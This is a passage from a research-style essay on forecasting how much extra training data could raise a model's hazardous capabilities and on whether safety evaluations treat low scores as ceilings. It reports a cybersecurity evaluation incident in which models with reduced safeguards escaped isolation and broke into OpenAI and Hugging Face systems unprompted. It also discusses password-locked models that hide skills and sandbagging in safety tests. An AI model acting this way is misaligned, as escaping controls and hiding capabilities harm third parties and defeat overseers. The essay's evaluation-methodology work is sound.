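The emergence law predicts what happens as a model's overall loss falls, not what happens as the training mixture changes. Raising beekeeping's share of the mixture from 0.2% to 1.6% might teach the model a good deal about bees while hardly changing its overall loss.

One of Snell and colleagues' experiments comes closer, because it compared two versions of the OpenLLaMA models that differ only in their training text. Using their law and only the 3-billion-parameter models, they correctly predicted that the second version would begin to improve on MMLU at a higher loss, and so earlier, than the first. The versions' training losses were not comparable because the training text differed, so the researchers measured both versions' loss on the same outside text. A developer could do the same with two small models, one trained with the present share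 of the scarce data and the other with a higher share. This would show whether the extra data makes a skill begin to improve earlier, but the law is designed to find where improvement begins, so it is a poor guide to how far the score would then rise.

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* later applied the law to harder tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, using models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised success rates from 5% to as much as 44%, and the law accounted for 95% of the variation in one model's results and 99% in the other's. The law therefore describes the fine-tuned models well, but correctly forecasting a larger model's performance, as the original tests did, would be stronger evidence.

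An evaluator can also make an estimate without the emergence law by fine-tuning the present model on one, two, four and eight parts of subject text and plotting the scores. The experiments on early and late training suggest that the resulting estimate will be about right for an outsider and usually too low for a developer. It can also be too high if fine-tuning raises the score by teaching the model the test's format.

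### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show how much preparation can affect test scores. They compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on school maths. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 worked problems for maths. The gap fell to half a point on both tests.

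On MMLU, at least, the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but had not learned more about the subjects. When the researchers used the completion format from the filtering experiments instead of asking models to pick a letter, the gap almost disappeared without any fine-tuning. Someone who had attributed the original 7-point gap to more academic text would have greatly overestimated how much adding such text could help.

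The maths result is harder to interpret. Worked problems can teach methods as well as formats, so the older models may have learned some mathematics in fine-tuning. If so, the researchers removed some headroom from the comparison. Evaluators who want to separate learning the format from learning the subject should prepare every model with questions from unrelated subjects, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they checked whether their filtered models merely lacked exam practice.

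Giving each model the same practice also makes small trials more useful. Among the older models, MMLU scores normally rose above chance at about the scale of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about the scale of a 410-million-parameter model. A simple trend relating scores to computation also accounted for 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. A developer could therefore give each beekeeping trial model the same multiple-choice practice to detect differences in knowledge that would otherwise not appear in the smallest models' scores.

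### Ranking models by their potential

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 tests. They ranked the models on each test and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, the proportion of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. Without extra training, the average τ was 0.52, so two tests put about 76% of pairs in the same order on average. When every model first trained on each test's own practice set, the average τ rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, now ranks models this way.

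A model's prediction error on general text before any preparation was also a good guide to its rank afterwards, but only for models straight from pretraining (τ = 0.78). For models already trained to follow instructions, τ was 0.51. So an evaluator with access to a model's pretrained version can get a rough idea of the model's potential in a subject from how well that version predicts general text.

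This method has limits for estimating headroom. A ranking doesn't show how many points a model would gain, and none of the 61 models is known to have been trained with a whole subject removed. Rathi and Radford's models, which were filtered this way, predicted general text well but lacked medical knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six tests because of fine-tuning problems, such as when more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. These may be the cases where brief training can't supply what a model is missing. The method also needs practice data and permission to fine-tune, which outsiders often lack for closed models.

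### Is the skill new or was it there already?

When fine-tuning raises a score, the starting score doesn't reveal whether the model learned the skill or already had it, since a model that hides a skill and a model that lacks it can both score at chance. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to look at how much information the model has to take in on the way to its final score. Their measure is

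EDL = (total loss on the training answers, each measured just before the model trains on it) − n × (final loss per answer on a test set)

where n is the number of training examples. EDL, the excess description length, is roughly the amount of useful, general information that training has put into the model. With the loss in bits, EDL is in bits too.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 questions with four possible answers. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and end at 0.5 bits. The first model drops to 0.5 bits after 10 questions, so its EDL is 10 × 1.5, or 15 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole set, so its excess loss averages 0.75 bits per question and its EDL is 750 bits. The first model probably knew the subject already and only needed to learn what kind of answer to give. The second had to learn much more, even though the two models had the same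 scores before and after training.

*Bits That Count* tested the measure on several model families, with tasks ranging from arithmetic to science questions. Drawing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes took only a single example. In controlled experiments, this pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

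Another way to tell them apart is to limit how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training between 10 and 100 of them recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 10,000 parameters can hold at most 20 kilobytes, about as much as 3,000 words of plain text. That is too little to store a textbook, so most of the improvement must have come from capabilities the model already had.

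To measure headroom, an evaluator could start with this restricted training and count its gain as elicitation, then train fully on subject text and count only the further gain as headroom. The boundary between the two will still be rough. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a format causes a quick improvement at the start, and that learning about rare inputs adds little to EDL. If a vital fact comes up in one question out of 500, a model could learn it with almost no effect on total EDL, so the test should concentrate on the scarce subject.

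Some skills may not fit either category. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* copied attention patterns from a later stage of training into an earlier version of the same model. These patterns determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. With them, the skill appeared sooner than it otherwise would have. The earlier model had most of what it needed but lacked one part. A small amount of data that supplies such a missing part could have a large effect, and a low EDL would make the gain look like elicitation. Snell and colleagues likewise say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out a skill it already has.

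Evaluators can check their methods on models whose history they know. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide certain skills unless the prompt contained a password. According to the researchers' summary, fine-tuning was the best way to bring out the skills without the password, examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and directly altering the model's internal activity was ineffective. A good measure should classify these models' gains as elicitation. If a model from a data ablation is trained on the text it missed, the measure should classify most of the gain as teaching.

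### Tracing influential documents

Data attribution estimates how much each training document affects a model's output. One kind, called a datamodel, is usually a weighted sum. Researchers train many models on different subsets of the data and fit a weight to each document, which represents how much a test result changes when that document is in the training set. Adding up the weights of a new set of similar documents would forecast the gain from including them.

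*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) provides some evidence that small models can supply the weights. The researchers used datamodels from smaller models to choose training text for a model with 760 million parameters, then tested that model on reading comprehension and on predicting the last word of a passage. The chosen text gave much better results than randomly selected text whatever the size of the smaller models, though the benefit began to shrink once their computation fell to a quarter of the larger model's.

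Choosing documents is easier than forecasting a gain, because the weights can rank documents correctly even when their sum is wrong. The sum is accurate only if the thousandth document on a subject helps as much as the first. On the levelling curve for beekeeping, the slope at 0.2% is 20 points for each percentage point of share. Extending that slope to 1.6% predicts a gain of 28 points, but the curve gives 5. If the skill instead jumped at a threshold, every document would have a weight near zero below it, and the forecast would miss the jump. Attribution is therefore best for small changes and for choosing which kinds of document to include in the trials.

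### Borrowing a curve from another subject

If nobody wants to train models on more hazardous text, the evaluator can measure a full curve in a proxy subject and apply its shape to the hazardous one. In the beekeeping example, the developer might already have trained models on cheese-making text at shares up to 1.6% and found that scores level off. That would support using the levelling curve, which gives a gain of about 5 points.

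An evaluator who uses the proxy subject's curve to forecast the target assumes that scores in both subjects respond to data in the same way. That may not hold, because the best number of repeats and the benefit of early training both differed between subjects in earlier experiments. If the proxy depends on many separate facts and the target depends on a few long procedures, the borrowed curve will probably be too smooth and miss thresholds. If ordinary web text already covers much of the target but little of the proxy, the forecast will probably be too high.

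The developer can test how accurate this method is on harmless subjects. If it has full curves for ten of them, it can hide the upper part of each curve in turn, predict that part from the other nine, and record the error. The spread of those errors is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty about the hazardous subject, because that subject may differ more from the ten than they differ from one another.

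A proxy can also be an easier task in the same subject. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research that predicts results on harder tasks from simpler ones when the two are strongly correlated. It also cites a finding that abilities which appear suddenly are harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. For beekeeping, the developer could test whether the trial models recognise each individual sign of a sick hive. If they get better at this but still can't diagnose the hive, a threshold becomes more likely.

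### What an evaluator could report

Headroom depends on who adds the data and how much there is, so a useful estimate states both. Suppose the beekeeping developer trains its full model on 1 trillion tokens. If beekeeping text has a 0.2% share, that is 2 billion tokens, made up of 1 billion distinct tokens seen twice. Five passes over the same text would raise the share to only 0.5%. Reaching 1.6% in five passes takes 3.2 billion distinct tokens, so the developer would have to find or write another 2.2 billion.

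A report based on a 5,000-question test might look like this. The first two ranges combine the straight line and the levelling curve with the uncertainty from the test, and the last is an invented measurement.

| Who adds the data | Budget | Distinct beekeeping text | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, using present text | One full training run | 1 billion tokens | 2 to 7 points |
| Developer, with new text | One full training run, plus the cost of the text | 3.2 billion tokens | 4 to 15 points, or about 20 with a threshold below 1.6% |
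| Outsider with the weights | $10,000 of computing | 100 million tokens | 1 to 4 points, measured by fine-tuning |

The first row's forecast is much narrower than the second's because the supply of text keeps the share close to the tested range. It may be slightly too high, since repeated text helps less than fresh text. The threshold needs its own entry because averaging it with the other forecasts would give about 12 points and hide the possibility that matters most for safety.

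The report should also give the sizes of the trial models and the full model. If the trial models had 1 billion parameters and the full model has 30 billion, the developer's ranges are based on the assumption that the gain is the same at both sizes. In the filtering experiments, the effect of a subject's text grew with model size, so these ranges are more likely to be too low than too high. Repeating the trials at two or three sizes would show whether the gain grows with size. If it does, the developer could raise the upper end of each range to match.

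## Should safety evaluations treat current capability as a ceiling?

A developer that releases a model because it scored low in a hazardous subject is treating that score as a ceiling on the model's capability. This assumes that testers drew out the model's best performance and that no relevant actor can cheaply train it further in that subject. If both assumptions are true, the score limits what anyone can do with the model, and therefore limits the risk.

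The argument can fail even when the decision to release is right. Suppose the developer considers a model dangerous if it can score 70% on some test. The most that a particular person or group can get from the model is

reachable score = measured score + points the testers missed + headroom within that group's reach

If a model scores 50%, but the testers missed 3 points of its ability and the group could add 10 more through training, it could reach 63%. That is above the measured score but still below the developer's threshold, so the release is safe by that standard. If training could add 20 points instead, the model would reach 73%, which is over the threshold, and the release would be a mistake. The developer therefore only has to show that the model would stay below the threshold, even if training could still improve it.

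There are good reasons to doubt the first premise. Anthropic (2026) admits in a history of its safety policy that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought a large underestimate was unlikely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Better testing can at least reduce the number of points that testers miss. Even perfect testing would leave the second premise uncertain, because it depends on who can train the model.

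### Who could add the data?

The second premise is most plausible for a closed model that customers can only send prompts to. They can't change its parameters, so they can't improve it by training. They can still put missing facts in the prompt or have the model search for them, so the developer should run its tests with search available. After release, as Zhang notes, the developer can update its filters, watch for misuse, withdraw access or shut the system down, so it can still limit the damage if the score was misleading.

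Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A customer with enough text on a scarce subject could achieve some of the improvement that more training data would bring. The developer can inspect the text, cap the amount and test the resulting model. The cap is probably more reliable than inspection, because a drug company and an attacker might upload many of the same papers.

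OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, lists enabling fine-tuning as a change that can require a new assessment. But a footnote makes an exception when OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model that it has judged to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which it requires strong safeguards before release. The fine-tuned model ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. A developer that has never estimated how much a model's skill would grow with more training data may not know that it has such a reason.

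The second premise is much harder to defend for an open-weight model, because anyone can train the model further in private and the developer cannot recall it. Whether the premise holds depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. Zhang proposes describing possible attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would write this description before testing so that they can't choose a weak attacker after seeing the results.

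Evaluators can easily underestimate the effect of time. A developer might spend weeks on a fine-tuning test, but people can keep the weights for years. In that time, training may become cheaper and new data may appear, so an attacker could reach more of the headroom even though the model hasn't changed.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can train them in the same ways. Fewer people could do this, but anyone able to steal from a well-defended company probably has the money and skill for serious training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, at its higher capability levels, developers guard against catastrophic harm from "stolen or modified model weights". However, a model's protection can depend on its score. For example, OpenAI requires its High security standard for models that reach High capability. A model that scores low only because it was trained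 on little data about the subject could therefore get weaker protection, even though a thief could train it past the threshold. A company may still protect all its leading models equally well for commercial reasons, but a low score gives it no safety reason to.

The developer can gain the most headroom, because it can change the training mixture for its next version. Testing each version before anyone uses it would address this, but a developer that treats today's score as a limit may start building safeguards too late or skip the tests for what looks like a minor update. A short round of midtraining could greatly raise a subject's share of the training data while using little computation and hardly changing general test scores. A rule that requires new tests only after a large increase in computation would miss it. OpenAI's rules cover updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in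 capability", but the company would notice such an increase only if it tested the right subject.

### The case for trusting the score

Even when anyone can download a model's weights, adding data may be hard because suitable data may not exist, and repeating a small amount of text soon stops helping. This argument is strong for subjects with a small literature, which a developer can check by estimating how much text exists, but weak for viral proteins, where researchers cheaply undid the effect of data filtering by training on existing sequences. A shortage may also be temporary, because scientists keep publishing new measurements and a stronger model can write text that teaches a weaker one.

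The best argument for the ceiling assumption is probably that much practical knowledge is unwritten, so more text may not teach it to a model. This suggests that models have less room to improve in hands-on biology than tests of factual knowledge imply. The argument applies much less to computer security, and it is unclear how much of biology models can't learn from text. Zhang reports that in August 2025 the best models scored within five percentage points of an estimate of expert performance on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Either models can infer some of what scientists don't write down, or the test doesn't measure tacit knowledge well.

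Training also takes money and expertise. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. This requirement limits a novice working alone, but a novice could also download a model that someone else has trained. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, which no longer refuse unsafe requests. The relevant limit is therefore the money and expertise of the best-equipped group willing to share its work. A group that had trained a model for serious harm might prefer to keep it secret, so a novice can count less on finding such a model than on finding one that merely stops refusing.

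General ability may matter more than training data on a particular subject, as the results for gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest for hacking. Someone who can afford to teach a model about software flaws may not be able to make it better at long tasks. But this argument gets weaker as open-weight models improve at such tasks.

Each of these points could justify a low estimate of headroom for a particular subject and attacker. But a low test score is not evidence for any of them, so the developer has to check separately how much data exists, whether the knowledge can be written down and what the training would cost.

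### What current rules require

OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", even though its tests are meant to approximate everything that the attacker it has in mind could get out of a model. Testers use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The *Preparedness Framework* also matches the test to the attacker's access, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

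OpenAI's reason is that people keep finding better ways to use models and elicit their capabilities, which casts doubt on the first premise. Someone might also add a large amount of training data on the subject. This is a separate reason to doubt the score, and OpenAI does not mention it there.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the lower-bound wording and adds a promise of "appropriate safety margins", but does not quantify them. As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This is a cautious way to handle a borderline result, but it would not help with a model that scores far below the threshold because its training data barely covered the subject.

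An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a numerical margin, a "6x scaling buffer" meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale between evaluations. In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer. Anthropic could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. Even a reliable buffer of this kind would have covered growth in scale, not a change in how much data a model had on one subject.

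According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July relies more on written arguments about risk. Anthropic promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. The policy's main sections require evidence about capabilities but do not prescribe a fine-tuning test or a numerical margin. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models, the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

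Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety sets the standard that evaluators should try as hard to elicit a model's capabilities as a motivated bad actor would. For an open-weight model, meeting this standard would require a serious attempt at further training. But the paper describes a research approach, not a condition for release.

The European Union's code of practice has more legal weight. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. METR's (2025) template for such frameworks has sections on adequate resources for evaluation, rigorous testing and updating the reports about each model.

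The Future of Life Institute reads the code as requiring elicitation to match what potential misusers can do. If that reading is right, a developer presumably has to fine-tune any model that misusers could fine-tune. It is less clear whether the developer must also consider a misuser who adds billions of tokens of new text, which is closer to teaching a skill than to eliciting one.

In their main rules for assessing capability, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks what share of the training data came from the subject under test. Both mention training data, but OpenAI wants to protect it from theft and Anthropic plans to check it for material that conflicts with the published principles for its models' behaviour. The elicitation standards in Google DeepMind's paper and the EU code do not depend on that share either, because testers can try as hard as an attacker would without knowing what the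 model was trained on.

OpenAI could account for a subject's share of the training data under its existing rules. When it accepts a risk, it documents "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification might no longer hold. For a model trained on little data in a subject, a large increase in that data would be one of those conditions.

Outsiders would have trouble checking any of this, because the promises are vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some of the frameworks have changed since. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but few actions would clearly violate a promise of "appropriate" margins.

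### A fixed safety margin

The simplest response is to lower the score at which a developer must act. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Adding a margin takes little effort because it requires no further training, but it can delay safe models.

Suppose the danger threshold is 70%, and the developer releases a model only if it scores below 60%. Two invented models show how a margin of 10 points can go wrong in both directions:

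| Exposure to the subject | Measured score | Headroom within reach | Reachable score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 52% | 22 points | 74% | Release, wrongly |
| A great deal | 63% | 2 points | 65% | Withhold, unnecessarily |

The developer withholds the safer model and releases the more dangerous one. A margin of 20 points would block both releases, but it would also block many models that could never reach 70%. The filtering experiments are little help in choosing the margin, because the gaps varied widely and grew with model size.

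A better margin would depend on how much the model was trained on the subject and on who will have access to the model. OpenAI already has a similar rule for sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse in safety tests than it would in real use. If testers can't overcome the sandbagging, the company may replace the measured score with a conservative upper estimate. A developer could do the same for a model that was hardly trained on a subject, and use a higher estimate if the developer plans to release the weights.

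### Disclosure of what the developer filtered

To set such a margin, an outside evaluator needs to know how much text on the subject the model saw. A developer that has filtered its data could report the subject's approximate share of the training data before and after filtering, and any later training stage that restored some of it. This should take little extra work if the developer counted the text when filtering it. Outsiders could then tell whether a model with a low score had seen ample text on the subject or almost none.

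The figures alone would not measure headroom. A model can learn a subject from related text, so it might have considerable skill and little headroom even if the subject's share of its training data is close to zero. A large filter can also remove mostly less relevant material, as the widest one in the protein experiments did, so the amount removed can overstate headroom. It would also be a mistake to conclude that a model is safe because its developer filtered out hazardous text, since for an open-weight model the filter may be the reason further training would increase its skill.

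OpenAI's account of gpt-oss is an example of partial disclosure. Wallace and colleagues say roughly how much the company cut its ordinary biology datasets, but describe the filter for hazardous text only in general terms. An evaluator would need to know roughly how much hazardous text the filter removed, because that text is more relevant to the danger than ordinary biology is.

Disclosure also creates a security risk, because an attacker could use a list of removed sources or search terms to learn what to add back. A public report could give only broad subjects and approximate shares, while regulators or outside reviewers get the details in confidence. Anthropic's policy already has a procedure that could work for this. The company can remove details of its training methods from public risk reports, but when it commissions a full external review, the reviewers see everything except what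 the law prevents it from sharing.

### Fine-tuning before release

A fine-tuning test gives more direct evidence than a margin or a disclosure because the developer tries to do what an attacker would do. It is also the most expensive response. To match the attacker that Wallace and colleagues had in mind, a developer would need to spend millions of dollars on computing and hire experts to build the training tasks, and it might have to repeat the work for every hazardous subject.

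For gpt-oss, OpenAI tested biology and computer security but left out AI self-improvement, the third risk its framework tracks. The researchers argued that the model was far from the High threshold and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to help much. This is a version of the ceiling argument, although they at least gave a reason for expecting little gain from fine-tuning.

A small gain in the test can be falsely reassuring if the developer used too little data or the wrong kind, or if an attacker later finds a better method. A large gain can be a false alarm if the model has only learned the format of the test, or if the developer used methods that no plausible attacker has. OpenAI used its strongest methods on gpt-oss, which was sensible for a worst-case estimate but may overstate what most attackers could do.

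### The danger of making the model in order to test it

If the test raises the model's skill, the developer has created the hazardous model it was worried about. Wallace and colleagues did not release the weights of their fine-tuned models. They published only a general description of the training, judging that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk of helping attackers. But someone could still steal such a model while it exists, and the testers have to run it to learn what it can do.

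Running a worst-case fine-tuning test can itself cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during the company's cybersecurity evaluations, for which it had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A worst-case fine-tuning test also has to remove safeguards, and it aims to make the model more skilled.

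Safer testing takes more time and computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. By then, it also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", the framework's highest level, in computer security. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on September 1, 2026. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not it plans to release them. A developer needs strong isolation before it starts testing a model that may be this capable, because the result may come too late to prevent harm.

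A developer can reduce the danger by testing only as far as the decision requires. Before training, it can decide what budget to assume for an attacker and what score would rule out release, then stop as soon as the model reaches that score. It can also try the method on a proxy subject first, keep the fine-tuned model off the internet and delete the weights afterwards.

Whether a developer runs the test should depend on who else could train the model. The developer has a strong reason to run it before an open-weight release, because other people can do the same training and the release is irreversible. If the model will stay closed and customers can't fine-tune it, outsiders could gain the headroom mainly by stealing the weights. In that case, the developer could use the training share and results from proxy subjects to decide how well to protect the weights, without building the more dangerous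 model.
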